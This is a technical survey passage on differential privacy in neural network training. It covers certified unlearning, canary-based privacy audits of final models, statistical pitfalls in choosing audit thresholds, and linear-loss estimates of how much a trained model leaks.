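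For convex losses, continued noisy training can reduce the record's remaining influence towards zero. In Cebere and colleagues' example, the influence levels off above zero because the loss keeps reinforcing the record's initial effect on the model. They conclude that continued noisy training cannot provide complete deletion for non-convex models such as neural networks. That conclusion is too broad for actual networks, since the example uses a loss designed to preserve the record's influence. But the example does show that no guarantee of complete deletion can cover every non-convex loss unless the method adds some further restriction.

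Partial deletion is still possible. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, prove an unlearning guarantee that makes no assumptions about the loss. It bounds by ε and δ how well anyone can distinguish the resulting model from one produced without the deleted data. Their method first clips the trained weights to length C₀. It then takes T noisy steps on the remaining data and clips each batch gradient to length C₁. The guarantee holds if the noise on each parameter has variance

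$$\tau^2=\frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,T}\,\big(C_0+\eta C_1T\big)^2 .$$

The two models being compared start at most 2C₀ apart, and each step adds at most 2ηC₁ to that distance, whatever the loss. For fixed τ, the ε in this formula falls as T increases to C₀/(ηC₁), then rises. It never reaches zero, which is consistent with Cebere and colleagues' result.

The method requires a lot of noise. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise added to each parameter over all the steps has a standard deviation of at least ten times C₀, even though C₀ limits the length of the entire weight vector. The trainer can then repair the model by ordinary training on the remaining data, which preserves the guarantee because it is post-processing. Koloskova and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing unlearning methods in experiments. But judging by the formula, a strong guarantee may require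 redoing much of the original training.

Their other method clips the weights themselves to length C₂ at every step before adding noise. Complete deletion needs this further restriction. On a bounded domain, each noisy step erases a fixed fraction of the remaining difference, so for any ε above zero, δ shrinks towards zero as training continues. If the allowed region is two noise standard deviations wide, fewer than 20 steps are enough to reach δ = 10⁻⁵ at ε = 1. If it is ten wide, the same guarantee takes about 12 million steps. At these widths, as with the narrow domains in the bounds for DP-SGD, one step's noise in a large network would erase the deleted record and nearly everything else the model had learned.

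## Attacks on trained networks that see only the final model

The constructed examples use losses designed to preserve one record's influence, so they don't show how much an ordinary network's final weights reveal. Privacy audits can test this by giving the attacker only the final model.

### From wrong guesses to a lower bound

A typical audit has five steps:

1. Choose a dataset and a canary, the record or gradient that the attacker will try to detect.
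2. Train many models with the canary and many without it, using fresh noise each time.
3. Give each final model a score, such as its loss on the canary, and guess "used" if the score is on one side of a threshold.
4. Count the false positives and false negatives, and replace each measured error rate with an upper confidence limit, ᾱ or β̄.
5. Find the smallest ε that allows error rates this low.

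Suppose the auditor trains 500 models with the canary and 500 without it, and the attacker guesses wrong on 100 of each. Both measured error rates are 20%, and the usual 95% confidence procedure raises them to 23.8%. The definition of differential privacy then requires

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{1-\bar\alpha-\delta}{\bar\beta}\;\approx\;1.2 .$$

If the auditor also assumes a Gaussian trade-off curve, the same errors give μ ≥ 1.43, or ε ≥ 6.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Most of this bound on ε comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

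Modi and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail when the attacker sees only the final output. In their example, the first step draws a hidden number from N(0, 1), and the second step includes the record's contribution only if that number is positive. The output follows N(0, 1) without the record and an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) with it. An auditor who fits a Gaussian curve would infer μ = 0.26 from a threshold of −2, but 0.74 from a threshold of 3. The central limit theorem that people often cite to defend the assumption covers steps whose outputs are all visible, so an auditor has to check the shape of the curve in the hidden-state model.

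The choice of canary also matters. An input canary is a record that the auditor adds to the training data, such as a blank image or a mislabeled photograph. A gradient canary is a gradient that the auditor chooses and adds directly to the batch's sum, without using a record. This is a fair test of white-box accounting, even though a real record might never produce that gradient.

If an audit's lower bound is close to the proved ε, a better analysis could reduce ε only slightly. A low bound may mean that the final model reveals little or that the attack is weak, and we can't tell which from the audit alone.

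The number of models tested also limits the lower bound an audit can certify. In 2020 Jagielski and colleagues audited small networks through their loss on a canary, and Dorseuil and colleagues have since rerun one of these experiments. At proved ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the lower bounds were 0.15, 0.37, 0.69 and 0.94. The audit inserted four copies of the canary, divided the resulting ε by four, and tested 500 models on each side at 99% confidence. Even an attacker who never guessed wrong could not have certified more than about 1.14, so the lower bound at ε = 8 is weak evidence about the actual privacy loss.

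Later loss-based audits had better statistics, but their estimates still fell far below the guaranteed ε. With a guarantee of ε = 8, De and colleagues found an empirical ε of about 2 on MNIST, and Nasr and colleagues found about 1.6 on CIFAR-10 when their attacker saw only the final model. More efficient audits need more access. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) recovers about 6.7 under the same guarantee from a single training run, using an attacker who sees every noisy gradient.

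### Gradients chosen before training

Cebere and colleagues identify two weaknesses in loss-based attacks. The canary's gradient varies in length during training and may be much shorter than C, and the final loss reflects the gradients the canary contributed only indirectly.

Their attacker instead chooses the gradient, which is C in one coordinate and zero everywhere else, as in the 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues. The attacker fixes this gradient before training starts, sees nothing until training ends, and then measures how far the weight at that coordinate has moved from its starting value.

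They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network of 62,006 parameters and a ResNet-18 of 11.2 million, using batches of 128. They also trained a network with 68 parameters on a housing dataset, using batches of 400. The noise multiplier was 4, the attacker knew the batches, and each experiment used 5,000 trained models. For comparison, they ran a loss-based attack with a mislabelled record.

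The canary entered at every step, every 5th step or every 25th step. Training ran longer when the canary entered less often, so that it always entered 250 times. White-box accounting therefore gives the same guarantee in all three cases, μ = √250/4 = 3.95, or ε ≈ 24 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The last column below shows what the earlier formula for constant gradients would predict, not measured values.

| Canary enters | Training steps | White-box ε | Audit of the CIFAR-10 networks | ε if gradients were constant |
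|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 250 | 24 | Reaches the white-box bound | 24 |
| Every 5th step | 1,250 | 24 | Falls short | 8.6 |
| Every 25th step | 6,250 | 24 | Falls further short | 3.3 |

The new attack outperformed the loss-based attack in all three cases. It also reached the bound with insertion at every step, both when the attacker did not know the random starting weights and when the trainer fine-tuned only the last layer of a pretrained network.

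As in that audit by Nasr and colleagues, the other records in a large network barely affect a randomly chosen coordinate. A gradient of length C spread evenly over 62,006 parameters adds only about 0.004C to each. Even if all 128 gradients in a batch pointed the same way, they would add about 0.5C to a coordinate, where the noise has standard deviation 4C.

With 68 parameters, each gradient contributes about 0.12C to a coordinate, so 400 gradients could total 48C. The audit no longer reached the bound when the attacker used a random coordinate, but it came close again when the attacker simulated training beforehand and picked the coordinate that moved least.

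Cebere and colleagues conclude that hiding the intermediate models gives no extra privacy to a record used at every step. The case of linear losses had already ruled out a better general bound for full-batch training. Their audit shows that using real data and a real network does not prevent this leakage, provided that some record can produce the canary's gradient.

However, a record enters every step only in full-batch training. With batches of 128, a CIFAR-10 record enters about once every 391 steps, so even the sparsest schedule in the experiment used the canary about 16 times as often as normal training would.

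The gap at sparser schedules could reflect real privacy. It could also arise because the attacker cannot control the other records' gradients between insertions, whereas in the constructed loss landscapes it can. The experiments do not show how close an ordinary network can come to that worst case.

### A real image and a chosen starting point

The canary can also be a real input, such as the blank image used in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024). The attacker controls the starting weights θ₀ but not any gradient. Privacy accounting allows this because its guarantee holds for every θ₀. The attacker uses only the final model's loss on the canary.

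They first trained a network without privacy on half of the dataset, plus other public images for CIFAR-10, and then trained it privately on the other half with full batches. A network that already fits ordinary images well produces small gradients on them, so the blank image has more influence by comparison. On MNIST, five passes of pretraining reduced the average length of the clipped gradients at the start of private training from 1.00 to 0.51, and the audited ε rose from 3.41 to 6.48.

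The table gives their averages over five audits, each with 100 models per side. For comparison, the last column gives the typical result of a perfect attack on a Gaussian mechanism, with the same number of models and a threshold fixed halfway between the two means.

| Proved ε | MNIST, random start | MNIST, pretrained start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, pretrained start | Perfect attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
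| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 | 6.3 |

With so few models, even a perfect attack would typically give a result near zero at ε = 1 or 2, so such a result is not evidence of privacy. At ε = 10, the pretrained MNIST result is about as high as this number of models allows. The MNIST figures slightly exceed the last column, partly because Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose the best threshold after seeing the scores.

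Smaller datasets leaked more. With 1,000 records, the audits gave empirical ε estimates of 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10, at a theoretical ε of 10. A larger clipping norm gave looser audits on MNIST, but it also reduced accuracy, so the audits may have been looser because the model learned less.

They also audited a large network pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuning only its last layer on CIFAR-10. With 500 models on each side, the result at ε = 10 was 9.33 with the chosen start and 9.19 with a random one. (The paper's introduction gives lower figures, 8.30 and 7.69, but a rerun by Dorseuil and colleagues gave 9.14 for the chosen start.)

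Training only the last layer is logistic regression, which has a convex loss. The result is still consistent with the bounds for convex losses, because the rerun used 20 full-batch steps, probably too few for those bounds to improve much on white-box accounting.

A pretrained start is plausible, since many trainers begin with a public model that someone else made. Full batches, in which every record enters every step, are less typical. Cebere and colleagues also found no gain from hiding the intermediate models in the full-batch setting. Annamalai and De Cristofaro leave open whether an audit can be tight with random batches, a realistic loss and access to only the final model.

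### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

Both of these audits tried many thresholds and reported the highest lower bound, using the same scores to choose the threshold and to compute the bound. In October 2026 Dorseuil and colleagues showed that this invalidates the stated confidence level. Choosing the highest bound favors thresholds that look better than they should by chance.

The standard confidence limits on a classifier's error rates are valid only if the threshold is chosen independently of the scores. Cebere and colleagues argued that choosing the threshold using the scores is harmless because differential privacy limits every possible classifier. But differential privacy limits the true error rates, and the auditor has only estimates of them.

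Dorseuil and colleagues measured the effect by simulating audits of a Gaussian mechanism with a known μ of 2. At 95% confidence, the lower bound should exceed the true value in at most 5% of audits. With the best threshold, that share rose from 1.8% with 100 scores on each side to 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000.

One remedy is to choose the threshold on some of the models and compute the bound on the rest. Another is to use a confidence limit that holds at all thresholds at once. For n models on one side and an overall confidence of 1 − γ, this limit is

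$$\bar\alpha=\hat\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2n}},$$

where α̂ is the measured error rate, and the limit for β has the same form. At 95% confidence, this adds 2.7 percentage points with 2,500 models and 13.6 points with 100. A third remedy splits the scores into five parts, uses each in turn to choose a threshold, and tightens the confidence level to allow for the five attempts.

With valid methods, the lower bounds from earlier audits that had chosen their thresholds or numbers of guesses this way fell by 5% to 93%. The largest drop was for an audit with access to every step, at ε = 1. These are the results for the two audits of the final model:

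| Audit | Proved ε | Best threshold on the same scores | Best valid method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, last layer | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 | −74% |
| | 2 | 1.52 | 1.01 | −34% |
| | 4 | 3.47 | 2.74 | −21% |
| | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 | −12% |
| Cebere and colleagues, housing network | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 | −32% |
| | 4 | 3.31 | 3.01 | −9% |
| | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 | −7% |
| | 12 | 10.57 | 9.86 | −7% |
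| | 24 | 20.02 | 18.94 | −5% |

Part of each drop occurs because the valid methods are more cautious than necessary. In the simulations at 95% confidence, they overshot the true value in fewer than 0.5% of audits, although 5% would have been acceptable. However, the table shows only the higher valid result in each row, which is a mild form of the same selection.

The rerun of Cebere and colleagues' audit covers only the housing network, with a random coordinate and insertion at every step. Their original audit of that network had already fallen short with a random coordinate, so the correction explains only a small part of the gap between 18.94 and 24. Nobody has published corrected figures for the CIFAR-10 networks. With 5,000 models, even a perfect attack with a threshold fixed in advance would typically certify a lower bound of only about 22, so the reported value that exactly matched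 the white-box bound was too high to be a valid lower bound.

The main conclusion still holds. A canary that enters at every step leaks most of what white-box accounting allows, and the result for linear losses supports this without any statistics. A correction can only lower the audits' results, so at sparser schedules they still fall short of the white-box bound.

The last-layer audit remains strong at ε = 10 but shows very little at ε = 1. Dorseuil and colleagues did not rerun the full-network audits, which used only 100 models on each side. In their simulations with that many scores, picking the best threshold gave an estimate above the true value in at most 3.3% of audits, so the bias in the full-network audits may be small. The effect of the starting weights at ε = 10 should also hold, because Annamalai and De Cristofaro selected thresholds the same way for both starts.

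### A filter that lowers the audited ε

In August 2026, Modi and colleagues asked whether a trainer could deliberately reduce the audited ε. They added a filter to DP-SGD that scores each record by the largest entry in its clipped gradient. After every pass over the data, the filter removes the five highest-scoring records in each class from the rest of training. Over 100 passes, this removes 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

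The filter doesn't change the proved ε, because neighbouring datasets still differ by one record after filtering, and white-box accounting covers any pair of neighbours at every step. Each score depends only on the record and the current noisy model, so if two neighbouring datasets have reached the same model, their shared records have the same scores. Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1 in one dataset and 5, 4, 3 and 1 in the other. Removing the top two records from each leaves a score of 1 in the first dataset and scores of 3 and 1 in the second, so the datasets now differ by the record that scored 3 instead of the one that scored 4.

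At a proved ε of 10, the filter brought most audits of small convolutional networks close to zero:

| Input canary | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, filter | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image altered to fool the model | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Image built along the direction in which the data vary least | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

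Test accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less in these experiments, but the filter affected some groups of images more than others. In a version of MNIST where 5% of the images in each class had an unusual colour, it removed more than a fifth of those images and under 1% of the others.

These audits used 400 models each, assumed a Gaussian curve and chose the best threshold on the same scores. Modi and colleagues also report results that use separate models to choose the threshold. For a blank canary on the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, holding out half of the models gives a lower bound of zero even without the filter, so the filter cannot lower it further. The evidence is better on MNIST, where they trained 1,000 models and the filter reduced the lower bound from 2.31 to 0 with the Gaussian assumption and from 0.89 to 0 without it.

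They then tried to defeat their own filter. A canary optimised to avoid detection lasted about 17 passes instead of 6, but the filter still removed it long before the end. Attackers who controlled gradients did much better:

- In one attack, 500 identical gradients stayed just below the filter's cut-off. The audited ε was 27.26 with or without the filter.
- In another, 500 gradients pointed one way and 600 slightly smaller ones pointed the other way, so that they cancelled. The filter removed the larger gradients and exposed the rest, which raised the audited ε from 4.43 to 27.26.

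These figures measure leakage from a whole group of records, so they can exceed the proved ε of 10 for a single record. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce the cancelling attack with real inputs, because they could not control the size of the gradients well enough.

The filter probably protects the canaries it removes, since a record that leaves training early has less influence on the final model. But differential privacy must also hold for the records the filter leaves in. The filter removes a fixed number of records, so a canary can stay in training if enough other records have higher scores. An audit estimate near zero is therefore no reason to believe that the worst-case ε has fallen below 10.

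Modi and colleagues recognise that a low audited ε is not a guarantee. They propose using it as a second target alongside the proved bound, and researchers would keep testing it with stronger attacks. An algorithm that withstood those attacks for long enough would give theorists a reason to look for a proof. A trainer who reports the audited value as the model's ε is relying on nobody finding a better attack. Annamalai and De Cristofaro raised the audited value on CIFAR-10 from 0.69 to 4.96, at a proved ε of 10, by changing only the starting weights.

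## Estimating leakage by treating the loss as linear

For an ordinary network trained with random batches, the proved ε is calculated for an attacker who sees every step, while attacks on the final model usually reveal far less leakage. Steinke and colleagues propose an estimate between the two. They calculate exactly how much the final model leaks when the loss is linear, then apply the result to neural networks, whose losses are not linear.

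### The exact answer for random batches

A linear loss has the same gradient at every model, so each record x adds a fixed clipped gradient v_x whenever it enters a batch. The final model is

$$\theta_T=\theta_0-\frac{\eta}{b}\Big(\sum_{t}\sum_{x\in B_t}v_x+\sum_{t}Z_t\Big).$$

Suppose the attacker also knows which batches contained each of the other records, which can only help. Subtracting those records' gradients leaves the total noise plus Kv, where v is the gradient of the record in question and K is the number of batches that contained it. As with a single visible step, only the component along v carries information, and the worst case has length C. With independent sampling, K follows a binomial distribution, and dividing by C leaves a test between

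$$P=\mathrm{Binomial}(T,q)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2T),\qquad Q=\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2T).$$

If all the other gradients are zero, the attacker faces exactly this test, so no analysis can give a smaller ε that holds for all linear losses. With full batches, K always equals T, so the result is again the white-box value.

To get ε from this pair, start with the likelihood ratio at a point x:

$$R(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{T}\binom Tk q^k(1-q)^{T-k}\exp\!\Big(\frac{2kx-k^2}{2\sigma^2T}\Big).$$

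R increases with x, so the attacker's best test is a single cut-off. For a given ε, a program finds the point x* where R(x*) = e^ε and computes

$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\sum_{k=0}^{T}\binom Tk q^k(1-q)^{T-k}\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{k-x^*}{\sigma\sqrt T}\Big)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{-x^*}{\sigma\sqrt T}\Big).$$

It adjusts ε until δ reaches the target, repeats the search with P and Q swapped, and keeps the larger ε. Each sum has only T + 1 terms.

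When the record enters many batches and q is small compared with σ², the test is close to Gaussian with μ ≈ q√T/σ. The white-box approximation, q√(T(e^{1/σ²} − 1)), is close to this μ when σ is large but grows much faster once σ drops below 1.

### More steps can lower the estimate

White-box ε can never fall as training continues, because every extra visible step can only add evidence. The linear estimate can. At q = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, settings that Steinke and colleagues use to illustrate this, the formula gives the following values for δ = 10⁻⁶:

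| Steps T | Expected uses of the record | Standard deviation of the total noise | Linear estimate of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 15.8 | 3.4 |

In the first few steps, the record rarely enters more than one batch, so each further step mostly adds noise that masks a single contribution, and ε falls. Later, ε rises again because the expected number of times the record is used grows in proportion to T, while the noise grows only with √T.

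The early fall depends on the noise from every step remaining in the final model. With the regularizer that erases the previous weights at each step, the final model contains only the last step's noise and reveals as much as a one-step run. Its ε is 4.3 however long training lasts, so after ten steps the linear estimate would be too low by a factor of almost four.

### Tests on real networks

Steinke and colleagues offer the estimate for trainers to compute before training starts, and as a target for theorists who want to improve the proved bounds. They support it mainly with experiments. Two other facts suggest that a linear loss is a fair model for the most exposed records. The strongest gradient canaries push in one fixed direction, as a record with a linear loss does, and ordinary gradients have almost no component in that direction. Also, for a record used once and with no regularizer,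 linear losses are the worst case among smooth convex losses.

The experiments used both gradient canaries and input canaries. In some, the rest of the training data was real. In others, the researchers made detection easier by using blank images or records with near-zero gradients for the rest. For CIFAR-10, they trained 512 networks with the canary and 512 without it (an appendix gives the number as 1,000). For fine-tuning Gemma 2, a Google language model, they trained 128.

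| Training run | White-box ε | Linear estimate | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, batches of 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 2 fine-tuning, batches of 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The estimate makes little difference for CIFAR-10 but a large difference for Gemma 2. A gap as wide as 26 versus 6.0 suggests a noise multiplier well below 1, based on the approximations above.

When the other gradients were close to zero, the audited ε followed the estimate closely except in short runs. This agreement confirms the formula more than its use on networks, because if no other example in the batch has a gradient, the canary's contributions add up and the network behaves as if its loss were linear.

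With real data, the audited values were so far below the estimate that they hardly test it, and an estimate of 3 would also have passed. Because there were only 1,024 CIFAR-10 networks, an audit that assumes no particular trade-off curve could certify an ε of at most about 4.9, even with an attacker who was never wrong. Only an audit that assumes a curve could have shown that 6.34 was too low. Dorseuil and colleagues showed that an audited value can itself be too high if the auditor chooses the threshold after seeing the scores.

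Modi and colleagues describe existing audits, including two of the final model, as nearly tight, within about 30% of the proved ε. Those two audits came close to the bound when the canary entered every step, a setting where hiding the intermediate models also gives no benefit under a linear loss. This conflicts less than it seems to with the low audited values in the table, which come from random batches where the canary appears only occasionally.

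### A convex loss that leaks more

The estimate can be too low even for a very well-behaved loss. In Steinke and colleagues' earlier example with three steps and σ = 1, adding a quadratic regularizer that halves the weights at every step makes ε slightly higher than with the linear loss alone.

Halving weakens the record's earlier pushes, but it weakens the earlier noise too. The table shows how far the record moves the final model, measured in standard deviations of the noise that remains at the end:

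| Batches that contain the record | Linear loss alone | Weights halved each step | Weights erased each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Last only | 0.58 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Last two | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1 |
| All three | 1.73 | 1.53 | 1 |
| Resulting ε | 2.222 | at least 2.274 | 2.182 |

Halving makes a recent use much easier to detect than the linear loss does, and repeated uses still add up. Erasing the weights works best for detecting a single use in the last batch, but repetition no longer helps.

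An increase of 2% is harmless in itself, but it occurs with a combined loss that is smooth and strongly convex, so nobody can prove the linear value is an upper bound for all smooth convex losses with a regularizer. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the weights by much less than half per step, but over a long run it still limits how much old noise can build up, so the linear formula may count noise that is no longer there. For non-convex losses, the error can be as large as the whole gap to white-box accounting, because some constructed losses cause the final model to store the complete history.

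Calculating the exact answer instead quickly becomes impractical, because with halving each of the 2^T patterns of use needs its own term. The same growth appears in *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting* (2025), which derives the exact trade-off function for DP-SGD on the one-parameter loss ½(θ − x)². In its example every subset is equally likely, and the formula is

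$$T_{\mathrm{SGD}}(\alpha)=\frac1{2^T}\sum_{I\subset\{1,\dots,T\}}\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\frac{\mu_I}{\bar\sigma}\Big),$$

where μ_I is the shift when the differing record takes part in the steps in I, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the noise left at the end.

### Do large batches matter less than accountants imply?

Private training uses very large batches. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) finds that the best batch size often lies between 10,000 and 100,000, with around 10,000 steps. Steinke and colleagues suggest that batches this large may matter less for privacy than standard accounting implies.

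The reasoning is easiest to follow if the number of steps and the noise on the average gradient stay fixed. That noise is proportional to σ/b, so halving the batch size means halving σ. The linear approximation q√T/σ then doesn't change at all, while the white-box ε grows because σ is smaller. For 50,000 records, 2,500 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, a rough calculation gives:

| Batch size | σ | White-box ε | Linear estimate of ε |
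|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 19 | 14 |
| 1,250 | 0.5 | 80 or more | 15 |

The linear estimate rises slightly because the number of uses varies more, relative to the noise, when batches are small.

Accuracy also seems to depend mostly on σ/b once batches are large enough. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, batches of 2,048 and 8,192 gave nearly the same training curves at the same ratio of noise to batch size. If privacy depended only on that ratio too, a trainer could use the smallest batch in the table and get almost the same privacy and accuracy with a quarter of the computation.

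Trainers more often fix the number of passes over the data, so smaller batches mean more steps. At small q, the linear estimate then depends only on the number of passes and the total noise σ√T. Keeping ε constant requires σ to grow as √b, so the noise on the average gradient falls as 1/√b. According to *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026), white-box accounting gives the same scaling when σ is above about 1, but below that the noise falls almost as 1/b. Doubling a small batch therefore nearly halves the noise under white-box accounting but reduces it by only 29% under the linear estimate.

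This matters for accuracy because most of the noise in training is added for privacy. In the same paper's image experiments, the privacy noise was 37 to 103 times as large as a bound on the ordinary sampling error of a batch.

*On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) examines the total noise σ√T under existing accounting, also at a fixed number of passes. Total noise levels off as batches grow, so it is not enough on its own to choose the best batch size. The model also needs enough steps to learn. Stricter privacy widens the range of batch sizes over which total noise is flat, and favours smaller batches. Under the linear estimate, total noise would be flat for almost all batch sizes, so the need for enough steps would matter more when choosing one.

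The suggestion is plausible for typical records, but the case for acting on it is weak. The savings are largest when σ is small, which is also when the estimate is furthest from what has been proved. A trainer who chose batches of 1,250 in the example would expect an ε of 15 but could prove only an ε of 80 or more. Choosing smaller batches this way also doesn't protect against Cebere and colleagues' worst-case landscapes, because the ratio b/σ controls how much evidence survives there, and that ratio is 2,500 in every row.

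The final-model bound of Liang and colleagues suggests, by contrast, that larger batches improve privacy. With the noise on the average gradient fixed, the part of their bound that covers the record's current gradient falls as 1/b, where b is the batch size. But the rest of the bound is too large at realistic settings for this to settle the question.

### Later work with the same distribution

*Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues, 2026) audits the replace definition with a version of the same pair. In its worst-case dataset, one record has a gradient of full length and every other record contributes nothing. The neighbouring dataset replaces that record with one whose gradient points the opposite way. After the record has been used K times, the summed gradients have shifted by K for one dataset and −K for the other, so the separation is twice as large as under add/remove.

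Each estimate used 25,000 simulated training runs of 500 steps, at sampling rates of 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. The audited ε exceeded the add/remove guarantee and closely matched white-box accounting for the replace definition. A linear estimate computed for add/remove would likewise understate the risk to someone whose presence in the data is known but whose label or other attributes are secret.

A match with white-box accounting need not contradict the idea that the final model leaks less, because white-box accounting and the linear-loss calculation hardly differ at these settings. In the Gaussian approximation for the replace definition, μ is approximately 2q√(T sinh(1/σ²)) for white-box accounting and 2q√T/σ for the linear loss. At the lowest sampling rate, an ε of 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to σ ≈ 1.7, and the two values of μ are within about 1% of each other.

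The same paper also audits real networks trained with random batches, using only the final model. When the researchers fine-tuned the last layer of a pretrained image model, their gradient canaries became less effective as the sampling rate fell. In a small network trained from scratch on shopping records, the ε measured with the canaries stayed close to the white-box ε for the replace definition. An audit can therefore come close to the proved ε even when each record is used only occasionally. This result supports both the linear estimate and white-box accounting where σ is large enough for the two to agree, but it does not test the small-σ runs, where the linear estimate is furthest below white-box accounting.

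Nobody appears to have proved that the linear estimate bounds the leakage for any natural class of neural networks. A trainer can use it to plan a run or to judge how much a better theorem might lower ε, but the white-box ε is still the one to publish.
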